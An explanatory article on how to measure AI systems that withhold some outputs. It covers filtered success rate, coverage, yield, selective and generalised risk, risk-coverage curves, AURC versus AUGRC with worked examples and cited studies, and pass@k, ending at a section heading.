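# Filtered success metrics for AI systems: measuring quality only over the outputs a deployment policy allows through

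## What does a filtered success metric count, and what does it leave out?

A filtered success metric measures how often an AI system is right when it releases an output. Many systems withhold some outputs. For example, a coding assistant might discard a patch that breaks the tests, or a chatbot might reply "I don't know" instead of guessing. Developers of such systems often report a success rate for only the outputs released, leaving out the rest.

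A system scored with a filtered success metric has two parts. One produces an output for each task, such as a diagnosis, a patch or an answer to a question. The other, the release policy, determines whether anyone sees or uses that output. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) write these as a model f and a selector g. The system returns f(x) for an input x when g(x) = 1, and abstains otherwise.

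The simplest release policy is to give each output a confidence score and release only those that reach a set threshold. For software, a test suite can be the filter, so that developers receive only the patches that pass. A second model can also review the first model's outputs, an approach much older than today's language models. Garris and Wilson compared this approach with a plain threshold in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, using a system for reading hand-printed text at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their second neural network took all the character classifier's outputs as input and accepted or rejected each classification.

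The model that produces the outputs can also apply the policy itself, by answering "I don't know". Developers can prompt for this behaviour or train it in, but once trained in it is hard to adjust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained language models with three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. An external threshold lets the operator choose that share directly. The decision can also come before there is any output to judge. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to read a query and either solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Abstaining, rejecting, deferring and delegating all count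 as withholding, since in each case the system releases no output of its own for the task.

### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the policy releases it or withholds it. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) bases its measures on the four resulting outcomes. Suppose a system produces outputs for 1,000 tasks, and 600 are correct. The policy releases 500 outputs, of which 400 are correct and 100 are wrong. It withholds the other 500, of which 200 are correct and 300 are wrong.

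| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Withheld | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

This table gives five quantities. The last two columns compare a system that releases every output with the same system when it applies its release policy.

| Quantity | Calculation | Everything released | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | released ÷ all tasks | 100% | 50% |
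| Filtered success rate | released correct ÷ released | 60% | 80% |
| Selective risk | released wrong ÷ released | 40% | 20% |
| Yield | released correct ÷ all tasks | 60% | 40% |
| Generalised risk | released wrong ÷ all tasks | 40% | 10% |

Yield is coverage times the filtered success rate (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), and generalised risk is coverage times selective risk (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The two products add up to coverage, because every released output is either right or wrong.

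A developer could truthfully say that this policy raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, reduced correct outputs from 600 to 400, or reduced wrong outputs from 400 to 100. Someone deciding whether to trust a released output needs the success rate. Someone with 1,000 tasks to complete needs the number of correct outputs, because 600 tasks now lack one, up from 400. The number of wrong outputs matters most to whoever has to find and undo the mistakes.

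*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two easily confused kinds of risk by when they are assessed. Selective risk is the conditional probability P(wrong | released), which applies to a patient whose diagnosis the system has already released. Generalised risk is the joint probability P(wrong and released), the chance that a case entering the system will end in what the literature calls a "silent" failure, an error that no one has flagged. If the 1,000 tasks were patients, a patient who had just arrived would have a 10% chance of receiving a wrong diagnosis from the system, while a diagnosis already released would have a 20% chance of being wrong.

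Yield and generalised risk both divide by all tasks, but they count withheld outputs differently. Zhang and colleagues observe that overall accuracy (the yield) counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate, their name for generalised risk, counts it as a right one. A policy can therefore lower generalised risk by withholding outputs at random. If it withholds 500 of the 1,000 outputs this way, the released half will contain about 300 right and 200 wrong. Generalised risk falls from 40% to 20%, but the filtered success rate stays at 60% because random withholding doesn't favour right outputs over wrong ones. The policy in the example removes 300 wrong outputs, but withholding 500 outputs at random would remove about 200, so good selection accounts for only the other 100.

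Some evaluators combine correct, wrong and withheld outputs into one score. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which deals with models that read text in images, uses "effective reliability", which subtracts wrong releases from correct releases and divides the result by the total number of tasks. The example goes from 20% to 30% on that score. Each wrong release cancels one correct release, and a withheld output counts as zero. Whether this weighting is sensible depends on the use.

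### What the released row leaves out

The filtered success rate depends only on the top row of the first table, so it stays at 80% however many of the 500 withheld outputs were right. If all of them were wrong, the producing part alone would be right 40% of the time, and the policy would have doubled that rate without withholding any correct outputs. If all of them were right, the producing part alone would be right 90% of the time, and the policy would have lowered that rate to 80%.

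Condessa and colleagues point out that two policies can both score 100% even when one of them also withholds correct outputs. In the example, a policy that released exactly the 600 correct outputs would score 100% with a yield of 60%. A policy that released one correct output and nothing else would also score 100%, but with a yield of 0.1%.

If the policy releases nothing, the filtered rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *REIN* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to check their own answers and to abstain, leaves the rate undefined in that case and sets coverage and yield to zero. When someone averages filtered rates over several categories of task, any category in which the system released nothing is left out, and readers can't see that complete failure to deliver unless the evaluator also reports coverage.

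Filling in the bottom row takes extra work. An evaluator can grade outputs withheld by a threshold, but when a model says "I don't know", there is no answer to grade. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by making each trained model attempt every evaluation query five times, including the queries it had chosen to delegate. They counted an open-ended mathematics query as within the model's ability if any of the five attempts was right, and a multiple-choice science query if at least three were, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. Whether a withheld answer "would have been correct" therefore depends partly on the test procedure, and a stricter rule would move some tasks from withheld correct to withheld wrong.

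Their results also show that similar totals don't mean a model made the right choices. One trained version of the model Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics queries itself and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these totals nearly match, it made the right choice on only 79.0% of the queries, slightly fewer than if it had never delegated.

The rate also leaves out which tasks the system took on. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, the model that *REIN* describes abstained on 3.2% of the easiest problems and 31.8% of the hardest, so it answered a larger share of the easy problems. Abstaining more often on hard problems may be what a careful system should do, but it can also defeat the system's purpose. Fisch and colleagues note that a standard selective classifier for lung cancer risk may make predictions only for patients whose outcome is clear, which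 are less useful to the radiologists the system is supposed to help.

### The same trade in measured systems

Real measurements show the same pattern as the 1,000 tasks. *REIN* includes a test of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on MATH. When the model answered every problem, it got 41.2% right. With a prompt that invited it to say "I don't know", it answered 71.5% of the problems and got 54.1% of those right. The yield fell from 41.2% to 38.7%, while wrong answers fell from 58.8% of all problems to 32.8%. The 2.5-point drop in yield is not a reliable count of withheld correct answers, because a new prompt can also change the answers a model gives.

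The differences are larger among newer models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place, and both included an option to abstain. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the items it answered, 54.0%, and also the highest abstention rate, 68.6%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had an accuracy of 29.1% on the items it answered and abstained on 1.1%. These figures imply that Astra answered about 17% of all items correctly and about 14% incorrectly, while Sol answered about 29% correctly and about 70% incorrectly.

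Half the items had no correct option, so abstaining was the right response to them and no model could have a yield above about 50%. The yields therefore don't show that Sol did better. But Astra also abstained on 63.0% of the items that did have a correct option, and its 54.0% does not reflect that loss. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that accuracy and abstention must be read together. No expert in the field reviewed the questions, so the exact levels deserve less weight than the contrast between the two models.

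Papers use different names for the filtered success rate. *REIN* calls it "selective accuracy", Condessa and colleagues call it "nonrejected accuracy", and both Wilcox and colleagues and *Reading Between the Lines* call it "reliable accuracy". "Effective accuracy" is more confusing because it has two meanings. *REIN* uses it for the yield. Fisch and colleagues use it for something that a model improves by abstaining, which must be the filtered success rate, because withholding outputs from an unchanged model can never raise the yield.

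Papers also differ in which responses they include in the denominator. *REIN* counts an empty or garbled response against coverage, whereas Wilcox and colleagues exclude invalid responses from the calculation. Suppose that 50 of the 500 withheld tasks in the example were actually crashes. Excluding them would raise coverage from 50% to 52.6% and the yield from 40% to 42.1%, although users would receive the same outputs.

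### Where the reject option came from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer comes from machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated worn print and electrical noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. It considered two versions of the problem, one minimising the expected cost of decisions and the other minimising errors for a fixed share of rejected characters. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, part of an online bibliography of computer vision, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis) described work on a reader for the banking industry's magnetic ink characters, where misreading fewer characters meant rejecting more.

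Chow returned to the subject in 1970 and described in general terms how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best possible rule. For a choice between two classes, Condessa and colleagues explain, Chow's rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Its user must know the probability of each class given the input and the loss to assign to an error and to a rejection. Designers often have neither, which is one reason later researchers looked for measures that don't require assigning losses.

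The current vocabulary comes mainly from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They found that earlier work had mostly added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method, and they set out to describe the trade-off itself, which they named the risk–coverage trade-off. Their selection function g gives each input a probability of acceptance. Coverage is the average of that probability, E[g(X)]. Risk is the average loss on the inputs the system accepts, E[loss × g(X)] ÷ E[g(X)]. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this is the selective risk in the second table.

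El-Yaniv and Wiener then asked how much coverage a classifier can keep if it must never be wrong. They remark that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk, although their own formula for risk is undefined at zero coverage. With noise-free data and a finite list of candidate rules, a classifier never errs if it accepts an input only when all the rules that fit the training examples agree on it. The share of inputs it must reject shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. This coverage guarantee fails with infinitely many candidate rules. Even for simple linear classifiers, some data distributions force a learner that insists on zero errors to reject everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener drew the settings between zero error and full coverage as a curve, with risk on one axis and coverage on the other.

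## How is accuracy at a given coverage computed, and can the whole curve be summed up in one number?

Each threshold on a confidence score gives an operating point. An evaluator can find all these points from a single test set if every output has a confidence score and is known to be right or wrong. The evaluator sorts the outputs from most to least confident, then calculates the selective risk of releasing only the top one, the top two, and so on until every output is released. Plotting these risks against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The accuracy at any coverage is one minus the risk at that point.

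To illustrate the procedure, suppose a system produces ten outputs, six right and four wrong, the same proportions as in the 1,000 tasks above. When the outputs are ranked from most to least confident, the wrong ones come third, seventh, ninth and tenth.

| Outputs released | Last one added | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
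| 3 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

At 50% coverage the system has a selective risk of 20% and a generalised risk of 10%, which is the operating point of the policy in the 1,000-task example. As coverage grows, generalised risk never falls, but selective risk can rise or fall. Selective risk is 33% at 30% coverage and 17% at 60%, so an operator who tightened the threshold to release three outputs instead of six would release a higher proportion of errors. Risks at the left end of the curve are also the least reliable, because each depends on very few outputs.

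Tied scores complicate the sorting. If the score is only "passed the check" or "failed the check", many outputs share a value and have no natural order. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for image classifiers, averages the risk over random orderings of each tied group, so that the result doesn't depend on the order of outputs in the file. A plain threshold must release or withhold a tied group as a whole, so the operator can't choose the points on the curve that fall inside the group.

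### Fixing the coverage or fixing the risk

Evaluators read the curve in two directions. Risk at coverage is the selective risk when the system releases a fixed share of tasks. In the table, the risk at 80% coverage is 25%. Coverage at risk is the largest share of tasks the system can release while keeping selective risk within a limit. For a limit of 20%, that share is 60%, even though risk exceeds the limit at 30% and 40% coverage.

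The useful reading depends on whether the operator's coverage or risk is fixed. A clinic with enough staff to review a fifth of its scans has a coverage of 80% and wants to know the risk. A clinic that may not exceed a certain error rate wants to know how many scans will still need a person. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state both as optimisation problems, alongside Chow's older version, in which the designer assigns a penalty to each rejection. They prove that all three have solutions of the same form. The best policy releases an output when its expected loss is below a threshold, withholds it when the loss is above, and may have to randomise exactly at the threshold. Only the value of the threshold differs between the problems, so a score that correctly ranks outputs by expected loss works for all three.

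*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) shows how much the order matters. Phalod tested several small open language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. One was Qwen-7B, the same Qwen2.5-7B that *REIN* tested on mathematics. The model chose the answer option with the highest average log-probability per token and was right on 60.2% of the questions. Phalod then compared two confidence scores for these answers. The baseline score was the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option. For the self-verification score, Phalod asked the model in a second prompt whether its proposed answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "True".

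| Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge | Baseline score | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 80% coverage | 0.369 | 0.271 |
| Error at 50% coverage | 0.362 | 0.121 |
| Coverage at 20% error | 0.026 | 0.666 |
| Coverage at 10% error | 0.009 | 0.463 |

The answers are identical in both columns, so the whole improvement comes from sorting them better. With the baseline score, withholding half of the answers lowered the error rate only from 39.8% to 36.2%, which is close to what random withholding would do. An operator who could accept a 10% error rate could have released less than 1% of the answers with the baseline score, compared with 46% with self-verification.

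Error at a fixed coverage and coverage at a fixed error don't always improve together. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-verification lowered Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage from 0.444 to 0.395, but its coverage at 10% error went from 0.004 to 0.003. Self-verification would therefore have helped someone with a fixed review budget a little, but not someone with a 10% error limit. Phalod also found that it made results worse for some models, including an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the ARC-Challenge figures are the favourable case.

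### How far can a filter move the success rate?

A filter can't release correct outputs that the system never produced. Write *a* for overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, and *c* for coverage. The yield therefore can't exceed *a*. It can't exceed *c* either, because that is everything released. Dividing by *c* gives the ceiling on the filtered success rate:

highest possible rate = min(1, *a*/*c*)

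The floor follows from the wrong outputs, which make up 1 − *a* of all tasks. The worst possible filter releases those first, and then the wrong share of what it releases is (1 − *a*)/*c*, or 1 if the wrong outputs fill the whole released set. So:

lowest possible rate = max(0, 1 − (1 − *a*)/*c*)

A filter with no skill, such as one that withholds outputs at random, has an average success rate of *a* at every coverage. For a system that is right 60% of the time, the range looks like this.

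| Coverage | Lowest | No-skill average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 60% | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The range of possible accuracy widens as coverage falls. Below 40% coverage, a system with 60% overall accuracy can have anywhere from 0% to 100% accuracy on the outputs allowed through, depending only on the filter.

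Readers usually need to work in the other direction, from a published success rate *s* at coverage *c* to the system's overall accuracy. As in the 1,000-task example, the withheld outputs could all be wrong or all be right, so overall accuracy lies between *s* × *c* and *s* × *c* + (1 − *c*). If the success rate is 95% at 90% coverage, overall accuracy is between 85.5% and 95.5%. If it is 95% at 10% coverage, the range is 9.5% to 99.5%. A high success rate at low coverage is therefore good evidence about the most confident outputs but almost no evidence about the rest.

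These limits can also show why two results differ. Qwen-7B's original answers on ARC-Challenge were 60.2% correct, so at 80% coverage no score could have raised their success rate above 0.602/0.8, or about 75.3%. Self-verification reached 72.9%, so better sorting could have added little. Phalod also tested a variant that picks each answer by total log-probability instead of the average per token, and it reached 76.5% at the same coverage. Reordering the original answers could not have produced that result, so the variant must have answered more questions correctly, at least 61.2% of them.

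The ceiling matters most where accuracy is low. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used records of patients with rare diseases to test systems that suggest a diagnosis and then either endorse it or defer to a clinician. Eight small open-weight language models ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. If such a system endorses 10% of cases, at most 46% of the endorsed diagnoses can be correct, even with a perfect confidence score. A target of 50% is therefore impossible, and recalibrating or replacing the score can't help. The developers would need a more accurate model, a longer list of candidate diagnoses or a lower target. Three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4 models got 15.8% to 22.4% right, which raises the ceiling at 10% coverage to 100%.

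A ceiling of 100% means only that the target is possible. Exomiser, a tool that clinicians already use, ranked the right answer first in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases when Jiang and colleagues gave it only the patients' symptoms. When they released answers only for the 10% of cases with the largest gap between Exomiser's top two candidates, 29.0% of those answers were right, which is more than twice the no-skill average but far below the ceiling.

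*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the gap between the ceiling and the actual rate into noise in the data that no model could predict, limits of the model, errors in ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. A better confidence score can fix the ranking errors. Many developers try to fix them by calibration, which adjusts scores so that outputs with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But the common calibration methods stretch or squeeze the scale and rarely change the order of the outputs, so they barely change the risk–coverage curve.

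### One number for the curve

Researchers who compare many confidence scores want a single figure for each, and the most common choice is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average of the selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. With *N* outputs, the usual calculation is

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / *N*

where R_k is the selective risk when the top *k* outputs are out. The ten risks in the first table average 0.222. If the scores were random, the expected risk would be 0.4 at every coverage and so would the area. Franc and colleagues give the figure a concrete meaning: it is the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random.

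AURC depends on both the quality of the outputs and how well the confidence score ranks them. Suppose a system has 60% accuracy and its score ranks every correct output above every wrong one. It releases no errors until coverage reaches 60%, and its risk then climbs to 40% at full coverage. In a large test set, the area is (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*, where *a* is the accuracy, or about 0.094. A system with 95% accuracy and random scores has a lower area, 0.05, because it makes so few errors. For this reason *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of earlier work on language models' reasoning, compares areas only between scores applied to the same model and task.

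Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the area that a perfect ordering of the same outputs would have. For the ten outputs, perfect ordering gives 0.113, so the excess is 0.222 − 0.113 = 0.109. Rabanser and Papernot point out that the excess is also the area between the success rate's ceiling and its actual value. The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Random scores are equally useless at any accuracy, but they give an excess of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.31 for a system with 60% accuracy and 0.05 for one with 95%.

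### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

If the most confident output is wrong, its error is in every released set. It adds 1/1 to the first risk, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third, and so on to 1/*N*. An error in the least confident output adds 1/*N* to the last risk only. With ten outputs, an error at the top contributes 0.293 to the area and an error at the bottom contributes 0.01.

In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show that AURC in an unlimited population is an error rate in which each error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with confidence no higher than that one. The weights average 1. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit, so an error on the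 most confident output counts more in a larger test set. Among 10,000 outputs, it counts as much as 9.8 errors of average weight.

As a result, AURC can improve when a system gets worse in both of the ways that matter. Besides accuracy, that needs a measure of ranking. AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Traub and colleagues give a toy example with 20 predictions in which accuracy and AUROC_f both fall while AURC improves. It can happen with ten outputs too:

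| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the wrong outputs | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC_f | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |

System A gets more outputs right and sorts them better, but its AURC is worse because it ranks an error first. That error contributes 0.293 of the system's total AURC of 0.324.

Whether this result is wrong depends on how the system will be used. System B has the lower selective risk at every coverage below 40%, the two are equal at 40% and 50%, and A is better from 60% upwards. An operator planning to release only the top three outputs would be right to choose B. The problem is that researchers use AURC as a general ranking, even though it gives so much weight to that operator's needs.

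### The same area with generalised risk

Traub and colleagues proposed replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of errors among accepted tasks by the total number of tasks, *N*. The area under the generalised risk–coverage curve is called AUGRC. Each error adds 1/*N* to the curve at the point where its task is accepted and at every later point. An error's weight therefore falls linearly with its confidence rank, and an error at the top of the ranking counts about twice as much as an average one, however large the test set is.

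AUGRC has an exact relation to accuracy and ranking:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

To see why, we can pick two tasks at random and set the threshold at the second output's confidence. AUGRC is the probability that the first output is wrong and gets released. If the second output is right, a wrong output must outrank a right one, which gives the first term. If both are wrong, the first has the higher confidence half the time, which gives the second term.

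For a system with an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC_f of 0.8, the first term is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048 and the second is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, so AUGRC is 0.128. Random scores have an AUROC_f of 0.5 and give 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2. Perfect ordering gives 0.08, the lowest value any confidence score can achieve at this accuracy. AUGRC always lies between 0 and 0.5, and it improves when either accuracy or AUROC_f improves and the other stays the same. In the comparison above, AUGRC is 0.115 for System A and 0.170 for System B, which reverses the AURC ranking.

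To test whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters outside toy examples, Traub and colleagues used each metric to rank 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. Both rankings were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in which images were tested doesn't explain the difference.

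They also looked closely at one reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where one method had both higher accuracy and better ranking than its rival but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, four very confident ones caused most of the damage to its AURC. The images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may penalize a model most where the label is at fault. These experiments show that AURC and AUGRC disagree often enough to matter, but which ranking a user should prefer depends on the argument about weights.

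### Replies and later work

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, defend the heavy weight on confident errors as sensible, because high-confidence outputs are the ones that remain in the released set when an operator raises the threshold. This defence is fair for uses where coverage will be low, but weaker for a system that will release most of its outputs.

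When an evaluator compares several confidence scores for the same answers, as Phalod did with the baseline and self-verification, AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC_f. Accuracy is the same for all of them, so only AUROC_f can vary in the formula. AUGRC has an advantage over AUROC_f when the systems also differ in accuracy.

Both areas usually treat every error as equally bad. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that a wrong medication dose is not comparable to a wrong answer in algebra practice. They prove that two systems with the same accuracy can differ in utility once errors have different costs, and they built a benchmark of 15,000 questions with an estimated cost for each error. The objection is sound, but it concerns how people count errors more than how they draw the curve. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept other measures of error,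 as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. Estimating the costs is harder. For *UtilityBench*, language models judged which failures would have the worst consequences, and humans checked a selection of those judgments.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) examines how many test labels someone must buy to choose the best of several classifiers. Only the cases where the classifiers disagree matter for finding the most accurate one, but the cases where they all agree also matter for finding the one with the lowest AUGRC, because the classifiers may release the same answer at different levels of coverage. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels for the disagreements were enough to settle every choice by accuracy and none by AUGRC. Choosing by AUGRC would have required 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even for someone who knew in advance which ones to buy. In ten comparisons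 of confidence scores with pretrained image classifiers, Kuboyama had to read 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels to be certain of the winner.

Zhou and colleagues show that the usual calculation of AURC is in general a biased estimate of its value in the whole population. The bias disappears as the test set grows, and they prove that the error shrinks roughly as √(ln *n*/*n*), slightly slower than the error of a plain average. In simulations with logistic regression, *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) found that AURC varied more between runs when the training samples were smaller.

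Researchers also compute the area in different ways, which makes published values hard to compare. For the ten outputs in the first table, the plain average of the risks is 0.222. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range from 1/*n* to 1, which would give 0.224. Phalod adds a starting point with zero coverage and a risk of 1, which would give 0.252. Zhou and colleagues analyse an alternative set of weights, which gives 0.205. With a thousand outputs, these differences would appear only in the third decimal place or beyond.

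AUGRC also depends on how it is calculated. Its formula gives 0.130 for the ten outputs, the same as joining the points with straight lines, but a plain average of the table's last column gives 0.150. Kuboyama notes that switching between these two calculations can change which classifier ranks first.

The range of coverage can make a much larger difference. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* tried to reproduce a published AURC and found that the original didn't state its range. Some of the published numbers fitted an area that stopped at 73.7% coverage, and others fitted the whole curve better. For 300 problems and 63.0% accuracy, a perfect ranking scores about 0.01 if the area stops at 73.7% and about 0.08 over the whole curve, so a reader comparing the two scores would mistake the difference in range for an eightfold improvement.

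### Training a model on the area

AURC has recently become a training target as well as a measure. Luo and colleagues used it to fine-tune two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote an answer and then stated its confidence. The training program pooled 1,536 answers at a time, sorted them by stated confidence and gave each the AURC weight for its rank. That weight was the answer's reward if it was correct and its penalty if it was wrong. Plain AURC only penalises errors, which would have given a confident correct answer no more reward than a lucky guess, so Luo and colleagues added the reward for correct answers.

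They compared this method with two others: one that rewarded only correct answers, and one that also rewarded stated confidence that matched the actual chance of being right. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several pieces of evidence.

| Reward during training | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
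| No further training | 0.60 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correct answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| AURC weights | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

At full coverage, the model trained on AURC weights typically made about as many errors as the other two trained models, or slightly more. Its advantage grew as coverage fell, so most of it came from better sorting. The gain also held on six datasets outside the training data, where AURC was 0.41, compared with 0.44 without further training and 0.46 to 0.47 with the other rewards. The model trained for calibration was still better calibrated on HotPotQA, which supports Rabanser and Papernot's point that calibration and sorting are different skills.

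A model trained to improve the area under the curve can still have very low coverage at a required accuracy. Luo and colleagues tested the HotPotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, with a target of 75% accuracy on released answers. The trained models each answered 57% to 59% of all the questions correctly. With perfect sorting, a system with 58% accuracy could meet the target while releasing about 77% of its answers. The model trained on AURC weights met the target, with 78.9% accuracy, but released only 3.0% of its answers, or about 38 of 1,273. The calibration-trained model released 1.4%, about 18 answers, and fell just short at 72.2%. These are too few answers for a useful comparison between the two models, but both had coverage far below 77%. Luo and colleagues warn that optimising AURC doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular target risk.

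### What an area hides from someone with one threshold

A deployed system usually runs at one setting, but the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages over all settings, including many that the operator would never use. AURC gives the risk at 10% coverage the same weight as the risk at 90%, even if the operator must release at least 80% of outputs.

When two curves cross, the system with the better area can still be the wrong choice for a given deployment. In Phalod's test of Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-verification had a slightly better AURC than the variant that uses total log-probability, 0.143 against 0.154. At 80% coverage, however, the variant had a lower error, 0.235 against 0.271. At a 10% error limit, self-verification could release more of the answers, 46% against 33%. The variant also needs only one pass through the model, while self-verification needs a second prompt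 for every answer. An operator could reasonably choose either, so the small difference in area would be a poor basis for the decision.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of uncertainty in classifiers with some safety-critical classes, reports a similar conflict in one experiment. A policy that does best at 50% to 70% coverage can have a favourable area under the curve and still miss more critical cases at 80% coverage.

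If an operator knows only the approximate range of coverage, Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial AUGRC over that range. If the operator knows the exact coverage or the risk limit, the relevant figure is the risk at that coverage or the coverage at that limit, and two systems can be compared there only if both release the same share of tasks. Both the area and the point on the curve describe the test set, so staying within a risk limit on new data requires a separate guarantee for the chosen threshold.

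## How do pass@k and its filtered variants differ?

The measures so far assume that a system produces one output per task. A language model can also write many solutions to the same problem, often with only some of them correct. Researchers who test models on programming and mathematics therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. The filtered variants first apply a release policy to the samples, then calculate the same probability from those that remain. If the policy removes every sample for a problem, the evaluator must either count that problem as a failure or drop it from the average, and the two choices can give very different scores.

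### How evaluators estimate pass@k

The obvious method is to generate k solutions per problem and report the share of problems with at least one correct solution. That estimate is noisy, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed the one that most researchers now use. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. A program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's unit tests, which check its output for particular inputs. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

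pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices in which every sample is wrong. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that k samples picked at random include no correct one. If one of ten samples is correct, a random five include it half the time, and the formula gives 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, any choice of k includes a correct one, so the value is 1.

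The estimate is unbiased because any k of the n samples are k independent attempts. If p is the model's chance of success on one attempt, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over every possible set of k samples keeps the same expected value and removes much of the noise. Putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 0.41 in the example above, because it allows the same sample to be drawn more than once. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives values that are too low on average, even when n is more than five times k. With the shortcut, a model could appear to improve only because its evaluators generated more samples.

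*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the pass@k formula: the n samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and n is reasonably large compared with k. Filtering can make both assumptions less likely to hold.

Scores at small and large k can also move in opposite directions. Training can make a model right more often on its first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reports pass@k at five values of k from 1 to 256.

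### Who recognises the correct sample?

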